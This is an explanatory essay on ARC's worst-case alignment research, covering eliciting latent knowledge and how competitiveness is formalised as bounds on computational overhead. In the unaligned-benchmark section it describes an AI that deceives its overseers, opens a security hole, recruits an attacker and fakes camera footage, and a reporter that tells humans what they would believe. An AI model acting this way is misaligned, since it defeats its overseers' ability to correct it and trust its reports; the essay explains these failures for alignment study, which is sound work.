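# Bounded computational overhead as the test of competitiveness in worst-case alignment research

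## What worst-case alignment research looks for

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Worst-case alignment research is a theoretical approach to that problem. Researchers look for a training method that keeps a system aligned whatever the trained model turns out to be like, and they drop a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The method must also produce systems as capable as those from ordinary training, which takes no account of alignment, while using only a small multiple of the computation. Otherwise, developers who could get the same capabilities far more cheaply without the safeguards would be under pressure to do so.

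Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and its founder Paul Christiano, who earlier ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an aligned system by what it is trying to do. By that definition, whether an assistant is aligned depends on whether it is trying to help its users, not on how capable it is.

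### Egregious misalignment and the worst case

Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes how he works on one kind of failure, egregious misalignment. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The term excludes ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer or a misread instruction.

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations and how they change as they get bigger, none of which anybody yet understands well. Christiano would rather not rely on such facts, so he looks for competitive algorithms "for which we can't tell any plausible story" of how they lead to egregious misalignment. He admits that this standard is much stricter than working in practice and may be impossible to meet, but he sees some advantages in it. Thinking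 up one failure story is usually quicker than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can test and revise ideas quickly. They can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work there too. And a method that works across a wide range of imagined cases has a good chance of working in situations that nobody foresaw.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also worry, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that a strategy may work for AI of roughly human ability but break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

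The bar for "plausible" is low. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible. He found that one story, in which a model learns to predict the world by simulating it atom by atom, contradicts itself because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulates. A weaker version, in which the model reasons in terms that are alien to humans, remained plausible.

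Critics find the learned models in these stories unrealistic, and Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier. But he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is messy, so he thinks a scheme that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. This is a reasonable guess, but the rule may still exclude some methods that would have worked on every network anyone ever trains.

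Other commenters objected to the premise. One argued that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal, so it is odd to expect a method that avoids it under all conditions. Christiano compared egregious misalignment to a malicious zip file that makes a computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but a programmer should be able to rule it out however compression turns out to work. He added that few failures differ clearly enough from the intended behaviour for one to hope to exclude them in the worst case, which is also why he leaves ordinary errors aside.

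### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano measures computational overhead against an unaligned benchmark, an ordinary training method built without regard to alignment. The simplest benchmark in *My research methodology* has three parts. Developers train one model to predict what a set of cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. They train a second model to predict how people will rate the predicted videos, using ratings from people who have watched them. When the system runs, a planner searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

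In the failure story, the predictive model comes to represent the world better than the people who rate its videos understand it. Some plans gain influence in ways that a human viewer can't see, though the model's internal workings would reveal them. For example, the AI changes a few configuration files, which opens a security hole, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. It can then use that influence to make the cameras show false footage. Because this footage can look better than any future that could really happen, the planner picks the plan that produces it. Christiano thought a failure like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, it was enough that he could find no contradiction in the story.

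The benchmark is therefore both the unsafe method that needs replacing and the standard for how much compute the replacement should use. An aligned method is competitive if it does what the benchmark does with nearly the same compute. The overhead factor, *c*, is the aligned method's compute divided by the benchmark's at equal performance. Without this condition, the alignment problem could be solved by distrusting the predictive model and leaving it switched off. Christiano rejects that solution because anyone who gives up the model's predictions is no longer economically competitive. He told Filan that he is "really scared of" a serious tension between alignment and competitiveness. He also said that other researchers worry less because they expect people to accept aligned systems that are a little slower or a little dumber.

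### The diamond in the SmartVault

ARC's best-known research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is a version of the same benchmark. The problem is to train a model to report truthfully what it knows, including what humans cannot check. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, given a series of actions. When the actions are too complicated for people to follow, they judge the plan by the predicted video, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The natural attempt at ELK is to attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions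 such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the world into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer matters. Training therefore gives the direct translator no advantage, and if the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

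### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between two roles, which one person can play alone. The builder proposes an algorithm and the breaker describes how it might fail. A round on the SmartVault runs as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.
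2. The breaker proposes a test case. Here, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that point to it), but with different ones.
3. The builder says which reporter ought to emerge in that case. This is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's variables onto the human ones.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, namely the human simulator.
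5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. To do so the builder can ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new algorithm. The breaker has the burden of proof, which in ELK means showing that the model would give an unambiguously wrong answer to a question it understands, even though it knows the right answer.

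Under the general rule in *My research methodology*, a proposal fails if anyone can tell a story in which it is "either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive". So the breaker can grant that a method is perfectly safe and still win by showing that it needs far more computation than the benchmark. This matters because a builder who faces a safety counterexample can often fix the proposal by adding computation, for extra checks or a more exhaustive search. The breaker can then check whether the fixed proposal is still competitive.

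Players work on paper and mostly in outline, leaving out details they believe they could fill in. Christiano compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. The game can end with an algorithm that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of. Christiano counts the second outcome as a kind of victory too, because it would show where the difficulty lies.

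### How costs grow

To judge whether an algorithm takes too much computation, the players need a way to describe how much it takes. Computer scientists describe this by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. In a Bayes net, for example, *n* could be the number of variables.

Growth is linear if doubling *n* doubles the number of steps. It is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², which quadruples when *n* doubles. It is exponential if every unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles each time. A constant factor is a multiplier that stays the same for every *n*. The table gives the number of steps for four rates of growth.

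| *n* | Linear: *n* | Three times as costly: 3*n* | Polynomial: *n*² | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second takes about 13 days to finish the exponential case for *n* = 50 and about 40 trillion years for *n* = 100. Better hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times faster can only handle a problem about ten units larger in the same time.

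Suppose the unaligned benchmark takes *n* steps. A method that takes 3*n* steps has an overhead factor of 3 at every size, which is what bounded overhead means. A method that takes *n*² steps has an overhead factor of *n*, which is 10 in the first row and 100 in the last, and keeps rising as *n* grows. Computer scientists would usually call both methods efficient, but only the first has bounded overhead.

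In big-O notation, a cost is O(*n*²) if, for all large enough *n*, it stays below some fixed multiple of *n*². The notation leaves out constant factors, so 3*n* and 300*n* are both O(*n*). An overhead factor that is O(1) stays below some fixed number, but a developer's budget still depends on how large the factor is. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* that even after a convincing argument that the overhead is bounded, "it really matters whether it's 1.01 or 101 as expensive", and that only experiments can settle it.

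A problem belongs to the class NP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable. The known exact methods typically take exponential time on the hardest inputs, though many inputs may be easy. Exact reasoning in a Bayes net is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. A net of *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states of the world, and the crudest way to reason with it is to list them all. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the breaker assume only a reporter that does the best it can with the computation available, not one that reasons perfectly in the human Bayes net. The builder's proposal also fails if it relies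 on an intractable step.

### The odds that such a method exists

In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible failure story for it. He defended the upper figure later in the essay, and in the interview with Filan he spoke of "a 50-50 chance or something". For ELK alone, Christiano and colleagues report his estimate as perhaps 50%.

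He claims little support for these numbers, which he says come from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". His most substantial reason is a comparison with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they cannot. He acknowledges that those fields state their problems precisely, while a "plausible story" has no exact definition, which weakens the comparison. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel.

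Christiano told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether the theory was going anywhere. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed direction. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes a group that had moved on from ELK and organised its work around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how little computation an algorithm needs to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure. ARC's goal still includes a limit on overhead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the goal as an aligned system at "a manageable alignment tax", meaning the extra resources needed, or performance lost, by using an aligned method instead of an unaligned one.

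## Writing competitiveness as a bound on cost

A breaker can't show that a method uses too much compute until someone sets a limit. The natural way to set one is an inequality between T_A, the compute used by the aligned method, and T_B, the compute used by the unaligned benchmark. ARC has never published an agreed inequality. The phrases its researchers have used over the years translate into different inequalities, and a proposal can satisfy one and fail another.

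### The performance to match

Comparing the compute two systems use only makes sense if they do the same job. In an early essay, *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano remarks that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. The comparison therefore fixes a level of performance, such as how accurately the SmartVault's predictor forecasts videos it has not seen. T_B is the least compute the benchmark needs to reach that level, and T_A is the least the aligned method needs. The overhead factor c is T_A / T_B.

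Comparing methods at the same level of performance lets us measure lost performance as extra compute. Suppose a developer has a budget of 10²⁶ operations and uses all of it on an aligned method, but the resulting predictor is only as good as the benchmark would have produced with 5 × 10²⁵. The overhead factor at that level of performance is 2, even though the developer stayed within budget. For some methods, the overhead factor is undefined above a certain level of performance. A model trained to predict what people would predict, rather than what will happen, makes forecasts about as good as those people's, however much compute goes into it. Above that level there is no T_A to compare, so the method fails every bound discussed below.

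In ELK, developers can train the predictor exactly as in the benchmark and then attach a reporter, so the forecasts are equally good by construction. If T_R is the compute used to train the reporter, then c = 1 + T_R / T_B. A builder who changes the predictor itself, say by rewarding it for using concepts that people recognise, loses this guarantee. If the most accurate forecasts depend on alien concepts, the altered predictor needs extra compute to match the benchmark and may never match it.

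The benchmark also changes over time. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) calls the safe counterpart of a benchmark AI its "aligned analog" and requires it to stay nearly as efficient "as the ingredients improve". His short Python sketch imports a reinforcement-learning routine, which trains an agent by reward, from a module called "capabilities". A second function is supposed to turn the routine into an aligned agent. With this design, improving the routine improves both systems.

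To see what happens otherwise, take a benchmark that costs 10²⁶ operations and an aligned method that adds 10²⁵, so that c is 1.1. Someone then invents an optimiser that halves the benchmark's cost:

- If the whole aligned method benefits too, c stays at 1.1.
- If the added part still costs 10²⁵, c rises to 1.2.
- If the aligned method can't use the new optimiser at all, its cost stays at 1.1 × 10²⁶ and c becomes 2.2.

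This is one reason *Desiderata for AI alignment* treats freedom of technique as part of competitiveness. A rule against some technique may not disadvantage developers when they adopt it, but may disadvantage them greatly a few years later.

### What to count

Whether a method counts as competitive can depend on which resources the definition includes. Christiano and colleagues count only computation, which they compare with the computation used to train the benchmark. *Desiderata for AI alignment* includes engineering work for each new domain, data, computation, run-time overhead (extra work whenever the system is used) and research on alignment itself.

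Training compute and compute per answer are the most important pair to keep separate. Suppose a method adds 10% to training compute but doubles the compute for every answer, because a reporter has to check each one. Suppose also that training the benchmark takes 10²⁶ operations. If answering users' questions over its lifetime takes another 10²⁴, the total overhead factor is about 1.11. If answering takes 10²⁶, the factor is 1.55, and if it takes 10²⁸, the factor is 1.99. The factor changes with usage even though the method stays the same, so a developer can't learn the overhead of each part from a single total, and it is better to bound each part separately. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets one limit on the time to find an explanation of a trained network and another on the time for each estimate that uses the explanation.

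The overhead should include only the human labour that the aligned method needs beyond what the benchmark already uses. In one of the examples in *My research methodology*, the benchmark's developers already spend 10% of their budget on people who evaluate the planner's output, so an aligned method adds no overhead by needing the same evaluations. A method can stay within a fixed bound on the ratio of labour to compute and still become harder to use as training grows, because developers can scale up compute more easily than expert labour. Suppose a method needs one hour of expert labelling for every 10²⁰ operations of training. At 10²⁶ operations it needs a million hours, or 500 people working 2,000 hours each for a year. At 10²⁸ operations it needs 50,000 people.

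A count of operations leaves out the cost of research labour and data. *Desiderata for AI alignment* notes that a method which breaks down whenever the underlying learning improves needs continuing investment in alignment research just to keep up. Christiano would accept that if the investment were modest compared with what developers spend on capabilities, but he thinks it is very easy to be too optimistic about this in advance. In *My research methodology*, he expects that developers will still have to collect the relevant datasets even after someone has argued that these won't be prohibitively expensive.

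A method can be slow without using much compute, so elapsed time is easy to overlook. Christiano and colleagues compare a person facing an incomprehensible predictor to a civilisation that receives from aliens the code of the simulation it lives in. Discovering the rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. Working out how the finished code corresponds to familiar objects might take "a mere few years", since people could watch it run. Those years of study could require almost no computation, but for a developer with competitors, the delay could matter more than all the other overhead combined.

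But they don't expect anyone to have time to carry out such a study. They want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence, precise enough to convince themselves that a team could follow it given enough time, because such a description might define a training objective for the reporter. However long a procedure would take to run, it adds computational overhead only if training has to execute it, not if it only defines the right answer. When a builder's proposal contains a very long deliberation by humans and their AI assistants, the breaker should find out whether training has to execute that deliberation.

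Converting all these items into money and comparing the two totals gives a single c, but cheap chips can then offset a demand for labour that nobody could meet. Bounding each item separately is stricter and avoids this problem. Below, T stands for compute unless stated otherwise, because most published wordings refer to compute.

### Three forms of the bound

The strictest form limits the extra cost to a vanishing share of the benchmark's:

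T_A − T_B = o(T_B)

The "little-o" on the right means that the extra computation divided by T_B tends to 0 as T_B grows. The extra computation is then *sublinear*, meaning that it may grow, but less than in proportion to the benchmark. Equivalently, the overhead factor tends to 1. The simplest case is a fixed number of extra operations for every model. Another is T_B to the power 0.9 extra operations, which adds 0.4% to a benchmark of 10²⁴ operations, 0.25% at 10²⁶ and 0.16% at 10²⁸.

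*Desiderata for AI alignment* states this bound as a share of total resources. Christiano would call a strategy a success if the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and run-time overhead converges to 0 as systems become more powerful. If alignment takes a share s of all the resources the aligned developer uses, then c = 1 / (1 − s), so c tends to 1 exactly when s tends to 0. The share s is easy to confuse with the percentage increase over the resources needed without alignment. If s is 10%, c is about 1.11, an increase of about 11%. If s is 50%, c is 2, an increase of 100%.

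The second form is what this field usually means by bounded overhead:

T_A ≤ c · T_B, with c independent of scale

Under this bound, the extra compute can keep growing in proportion to the benchmark. A reporter that always uses a tenth as much compute as the predictor satisfies the bound with c = 1.1, but fails the sublinear one because the ratio never shrinks. The bound limits only this ratio, so the number of operations the reporter uses can grow without limit as the predictor grows.

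The loosest form allows the aligned method any cost that is polynomial in the benchmark's:

T_A ≤ poly(T_B)

A polynomial bound allows a method to use computation proportional to the square or cube of T_B, even though the overhead factor then grows without limit. Theoretical computer scientists often use polynomial bounds because they stay polynomial when one algorithm calls another, and because proofs don't have to track machine details. But such a bound is a strange choice for comparing products that compete in a market. The relative overhead of a quadratic method grows with each improvement in the benchmark, so the pressure to abandon the method is greatest for the most powerful systems.

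Another problem with the polynomial bound is that it depends on the unit of computation. The factor c is a pure number, so it is the same whether one counts single operations or days on a cluster. But suppose the benchmark takes 10²⁶ operations. If the unit is one operation, its square is 10⁵² operations. If the unit is a block of 10²⁰ operations, the benchmark takes 10⁶ blocks, and its square is 10¹² blocks, or 10³² operations. So "quadratic" describes only a rate of growth, and one also needs the coefficient to calculate how much computation the bound allows.

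Any method that meets the sublinear bound also meets the constant bound, as long as its overhead is finite at small scales too, and any method that meets the constant bound also meets the polynomial bound, but the reverse is not true in either case.

*Desiderata for AI alignment* gives a reason to insist on the strictest bound. It argues that it is easy to tell whether a solution is plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. A researcher who allows a little slack has to guess how large the eventual overhead will be, and such guesses tend to be optimistic. This is a good reason to set a demanding target during research, but a weaker reason to reject a finished method with a steady 5% overhead, because by then someone could measure the overhead.

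Sublinear growth can also be a weaker guarantee than it sounds. An overhead equal to T_B divided by the number of zeros in T_B is sublinear, but it adds 3.8% when T_B is 10²⁶ operations and still adds 3.3% at 10³⁰, when the benchmark uses ten thousand times as much computation. A constant 1% overhead would be smaller at both sizes.

### One method and one constant for every model

An inequality between two costs is incomplete until it specifies which models it covers, and who chooses first. For worst-case research the full statement is roughly this:

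*There is a method A and a number c such that, for every scale and every model that the benchmark could plausibly produce, A stays aligned and T_A ≤ c · T_B.*

"There is" comes before "for every", just as the builder commits to a method and a constant c before the breaker chooses the model. If the order were reversed, so that for every model there had to be some method and some c, the bound would not exclude any finite method. The ratio between two finite amounts of compute is always finite, so the builder could wait to see the model, run any finite method, divide its compute by the model's, and announce the result as c. A method whose compute grows quadratically would pass, with a c of 10²⁶ for one model and 10²⁸ for the next.

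The published statements support the demanding order, at least for the method. Christiano and colleagues want a single strategy to hold at any scale and for anything a model might learn. When they discuss how people could recognise the right reporter, they require a procedure for any Bayes net those people might receive, and a footnote extends this to any other model of the world that the breaker proposes. They also explain why a method that works only up to some size isn't enough. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works while the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. A real network is messier, and most of its parameters don't belong to a single unified model, so the same method might work until the network had 10¹² parameters, but it would still eventually fail.

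ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle all the counterexamples ARC had described so far. A strategy had to work in a situation with all the listed features at once, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. Many of the features have no upper limit. For instance, the predictor's Bayes net is arbitrarily large, and the gap between it and the simpler human one can be arbitrarily large too. But the humans have only a limited computational budget for training the AI assistants that help them understand the world.

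Each node of the human's Bayes net may depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's nodes, so the computation needed for direct translation grows without limit as the predictor grows. This rules out a fixed limit on extra computation per answer, since the breaker can always choose a predictor large enough that direct translation exceeds it.

It is also a problem for the sublinear bound, if that bound applies to each answer. Suppose the predictor has *n* nodes and a question depends on a tenth of them. A translator that has to read them all takes at least *n*/10 steps. If the predictor needs about *n* steps to forecast, translation adds at least 10% at every size, so the overhead factor per answer can't tend to 1. The sublinear bound is still possible if the predictor's work grows faster than *n*, as it may when inference is hard, or if the bound covers only training. A builder who promises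 vanishing overhead on every answer has to address this case, which a constant-factor promise may avoid.

The slides for *Scalable AI control* describe alignment as a "different problem for each possible AI". So Christiano did not require a universal recipe that aligns every kind of training. Researchers may design a different method for each benchmark, as long as each method works for every model its benchmark produces. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 formulation is similar in that every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm, which can be made to fit it. This is easier than finding one explainer for all training algorithms, but it leaves open whether the same constant must apply to all of them.

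### How the published wordings differ

With the three forms in hand, it is possible to say what each of the published phrases commits its author to.

| Source | Wording | Bound | Cost it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slides | "nearly as efficient as the benchmark", also as the ingredients improve | c close to 1, no rate given | Efficiency in general |
| *Desiderata for AI alignment* | Alignment's share of resources converges to 0 | Sublinear | Alignment research and run-time overhead |
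| *My research methodology* | Harder by a bounded amount, perhaps 1.01 or 101 times as expensive | Constant factor of any size | The aligned optimisation problem |
| Christiano and colleagues | "only a small amount more computation" | c close to 1, ideally sublinear | Computation, compared with training the benchmark |
| Reply in the forum discussion of ELK | Reporter costs perhaps 10% of the predictor | c of about 1.1 | Training the reporter |
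| Alignment Research Center | An alignment tax of 100% is a small price | c of 2, within a looser formal bound | Finding the explanation |

These bounds differ. A method that always uses 5% more computation than the benchmark is "nearly as efficient", but it fails the test in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, which requires the extra share to go to zero. A method that doubles the computation needed for training is acceptable by the 2025 standard, but few people would describe it as using only a small amount more computation.

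Christiano and colleagues come closest to combining the first two forms. Their text allows only a small amount of extra computation, and a footnote adds that the amount would ideally grow sublinearly with the computation the benchmark uses. The footnote must refer to the extra computation, because the total includes training a predictor as good as the benchmark's. The word "ideally" shows that they hope for sublinear growth but don't require it. Without the footnote, a reporter that always used 2% as much computation as the predictor would meet their requirement.

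The 10% figure is the most casual in the table. It comes from an exchange about whether competitiveness rules out every attempt to push a model away from simulating a human. The reply was that developers should leave the predictor alone and use extra compute only on the reporter. If training the reporter takes 10% of the compute used to train the predictor, and a better training method doubles that, the total rises from 1.1 to 1.2 times the benchmark, an increase described in the reply as not that bad. The 10% was an illustrative guess, and nobody had trained such a reporter. Still, it shows why ELK's overhead initially looked acceptable, since the reporter was expected to use so little of the total compute that even a large proportional increase in its training would add little overall.

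The 100% figure is also less definite than it looks. The Alignment Research Center writes in a parenthesis that if finding the explanation takes as long as finding the network's parameters, the tax is 100%, "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The formal condition beside it requires the explaining algorithm to run in time O(training time), which allows any constant factor and so would also permit a tax of 10,000%. The figure also covers only one part of a larger scheme. Building a detector for catastrophic outputs and using the estimates in further training would add more overhead.

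The dates of these phrases are weak evidence that ARC has gradually lowered its standards from an overhead that vanishes to one that doubles the total. Christiano mentioned the factor of 101 in the same year that he and his colleagues wrote of a small amount, and he mentioned it as a possible outcome that someone would have to measure, not as an overhead he would be happy with. The phrases also refer to different kinds of overhead. It is safest to quote each phrase together with the overhead it refers to, because "ARC requires bounded overhead" is too vague to test a proposal against.

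### A benchmark of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose training a benchmark uses 10²⁶ operations and keeps a developer's machines busy for 100 days. The table shows how much compute an aligned method needs to match the benchmark's performance under four overheads. The last column assumes the developer can't exceed 10²⁶ operations, and gives the size of the benchmark run whose performance the aligned method can match within that budget.

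| Overhead | Cost in operations | Time on the same machines | Benchmark run matched with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 110 days | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |
| c = 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 200 days | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| c = 101 | 1.01 × 10²⁸ | about 28 years | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Quadratic, T_A = T_B² | 10⁵² | about 2.7 × 10²⁵ years | 10¹³ |

The overhead in the first two rows is inconvenient, but in the last row it is prohibitive. If overhead is quadratic, counted in single operations, the developer's whole computing budget produces a system only as good as the benchmark would be after 10¹³ operations, which a computer doing a billion operations a second completes in under three hours. Spreading the work over more machines would finish it sooner but would not reduce the number of operations required.

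If the benchmark grows to 10²⁷ operations, the first three factors stay the same, while the quadratic one rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The constant-factor bound detects only this difference, so c = 101 satisfies it just as well as c = 1.1.

It is much worse for a developer. The limit on overhead is meant to ensure that nobody gains much by leaving out the safeguards, but at c = 101 a competitor who leaves them out gets the same capabilities for just under 1% of the compute. Christiano notes in his slides that if researchers can't produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems work, society faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers got. A yes-or-no test of whether overhead is bounded can't measure how close they got.

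Larger constants show more clearly how a method can satisfy the formula without serving its purpose. A method with c = 10²⁶ passes the test because its overhead is bounded. On this benchmark, though, it takes 10⁵² operations, exactly as many as the quadratic method, which fails the test.

The test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a method with little overhead in practice. Suppose a method takes T_B^1.01 operations, with T_B again counted in single operations. Its overhead factor is T_B^0.01, which has no upper limit, so a breaker could reject it. Yet the factor is only about 1.8 at 10²⁶ operations, and it doesn't reach 101 until the benchmark takes more than 10²⁰⁰. At any scale a developer will ever reach, this unbounded method needs far less computation than the bounded one with c = 101.

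A more useful claim specifies the constant and the range, for example that T_A is at most twice T_B for every benchmark between 10²⁴ and 10³⁰ operations. Developers could check part of such a claim by experiment, and it would exclude both c = 101 and the quadratic method. It would still allow the 1.01 power, since the factor there is just under 2 at 10³⁰. However, it gives no assurance about benchmarks larger than 10³⁰, which worst-case research is meant to provide. A builder who wants to satisfy both the theorist and the developer therefore needs an argument that the overhead stays bounded at every scale and a separate estimate of how large it is.

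## Why a solution with exponential cost counts as a failure

A method whose cost grows exponentially can still be correct. If someone proved that an algorithm makes any AI report truthfully what it knows, but needs 2ⁿ steps for a model of size *n*, a mathematician could reasonably call the problem solved. ARC's researchers would not. Their writings and the debates around them contain four reasons:

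- Developers would use the cheaper unaligned method instead.
- The cost would rise with every larger model.
- Unlimited computation might allow brute-force answers that avoid the real difficulty.
- Training can't teach a network to do something that no efficient algorithm does.

### Developers would use the cheaper method

Christiano and colleagues consider the option of not building systems like the SmartVault AI. They worry that such systems may turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one, and that person might do so despite everyone else's best efforts. So they want a method that removes the economic reason for taking the risk, which a vastly more expensive method would not do.

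One critic objected that the SmartVault is an odd setting for this argument. Its owner wants to protect one diamond and loses nothing if a neighbour buys a cheaper vault. For that owner, a vault that keeps the diamond safe is the better purchase even at five times the price. The critic guessed that the argument was meant to apply to competition between real AI developers, which seems right. But the objection shows that the incentive argument depends on market conditions, and it weakens if developers can agree to pay for alignment.

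Such an agreement only helps if developers can comply with it. A regulator can require every developer to use twice as much computation on each model, but nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so a rule that allowed only an exponential method would in effect ban larger models. The incentive argument supports a small overhead rather than singling out exponential ones, since most developers would be about as reluctant to accept a constant factor of a million.

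### The cost rises with every model

Society couldn't pay for exponential overhead with one enormous expense, as it paid for the first Moon landing, because each larger model would need far more computation. If aligning a model of size n takes 2ⁿ operations, aligning one twice the size takes 2²ⁿ, which is the square of 2ⁿ. A developer who used 10²⁶ operations to align one model would need 10⁵² for a model twice the size.

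A bigger budget or faster hardware does little to help a developer whose aligned method takes exponentially many operations. If the benchmark takes *n* operations, ten times as much compute trains a model ten times larger, but if the aligned method takes 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about 3.3 to *n*.

An exponential that starts slowly is harder to notice. Imagine an overhead factor that doubles with every trillion parameters:

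| Parameters | Overhead factor |
|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1.07 |
| 10¹² | 2 |
| 10¹³ | 1,024 |
| 10¹⁴ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Developers who tested this method on models of up to a trillion parameters would find the overhead tolerable. They might not learn that it grew exponentially until they needed the method for a much larger model.

The scale argument depends on which quantity is in the exponent. Suppose a method has to try every combination of 20 yes-or-no settings, about a million in all, and 20 settings are enough for a model of any size. If each trial takes as much compute as training the benchmark, the overhead is huge but bounded by a constant. But if the number of settings grows with the model, the procedure is hopeless. So a breaker who calls a method exponential should say what it is exponential in and show that this quantity grows.

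### Is ELK easy if computation is free?

People can solve some problems by brute force without learning much about them. If unlimited computation made this possible for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), that would be a good reason to keep the limit on computation, because the problem would be worth studying only with the limit in place.

The obvious brute-force strategy is to have AI assistants help people do science until people understand everything the predictor does and can label even the most complicated plans correctly. Christiano and colleagues reject this strategy only because it may take far more computation than training the predictor. A reader of their report therefore asked ARC whether it considered ELK solved if computation were unlimited. The reader suspected that it was still open, because most of the reader's own counterexamples made little use of the limit on computation.

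ARC's reply was a guess that the strategy "doesn't work anyway, at least not without a lot of work", though the counterexamples become less obvious and weirder. It listed three troubles:

- The training data are still finite, and nobody has a scheme for collecting them. A model could do well on the data and still pursue something else.
- People might never discover all the relevant science, however long they worked. The reply imagined an idealised deliberation called HCH, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. A guarantee that this process eventually works everything out seems close to a solution of ELK already.
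- Even if the deliberation went well for a while, goal-directed processes might arise inside it and take it over. The reply offered no remedy that does without competitiveness, and suggested that one might need at least a weaker form of it.

Another reader asked for any strategy that solves ELK and fails only because it makes the AI much less capable. ARC offered the example of a model that predicts human predictions instead of reality, which limits what the system can do. For a system with superhuman capabilities, ARC said it had no solution that was "merely very computationally expensive", and that finding one would probably put it most of the way to a full solution. It guessed that a method guaranteed to take at most 2ⁿ times as long as the benchmark would be roughly as hard to find as one guaranteed to take at most ten times as long. It also said that most realistic kinds of slowdown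 can become arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

The triviality argument is therefore weaker for ELK than it first appears, because nobody has produced the easy brute-force solution that the limit on computational overhead is supposed to exclude. ARC's replies suggest a more modest reason for the limit. Methods based on doing science "feel like they work if you have enough compute", so the breaker can simply object that they need too much compute. Without the limit, the breaker would have to argue about takeovers inside an imaginary deliberation, and it is much harder to tell who has won that argument. ARC also thought that ELK might stop being a natural subproblem without the limit, since anyone who relied on vastly scaled-up human deliberation would probably have to solve the whole alignment problem along the way.

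The argument works better for another problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up later. With a perfect detector of catastrophic outputs and unlimited computation, anyone could find a model's risk of catastrophe by checking every possible input. ARC points out that even with such a detector, it is unclear how to compute the risk efficiently enough. Efficiency is the only remaining difficulty, so ignoring the amount of computation would leave nothing to study.

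### What gradient descent cannot learn

So far, the objection to exponential overhead has been that it requires too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a 2022 post by Christiano, raises a different possibility, that training can't produce the honest behaviour at all.

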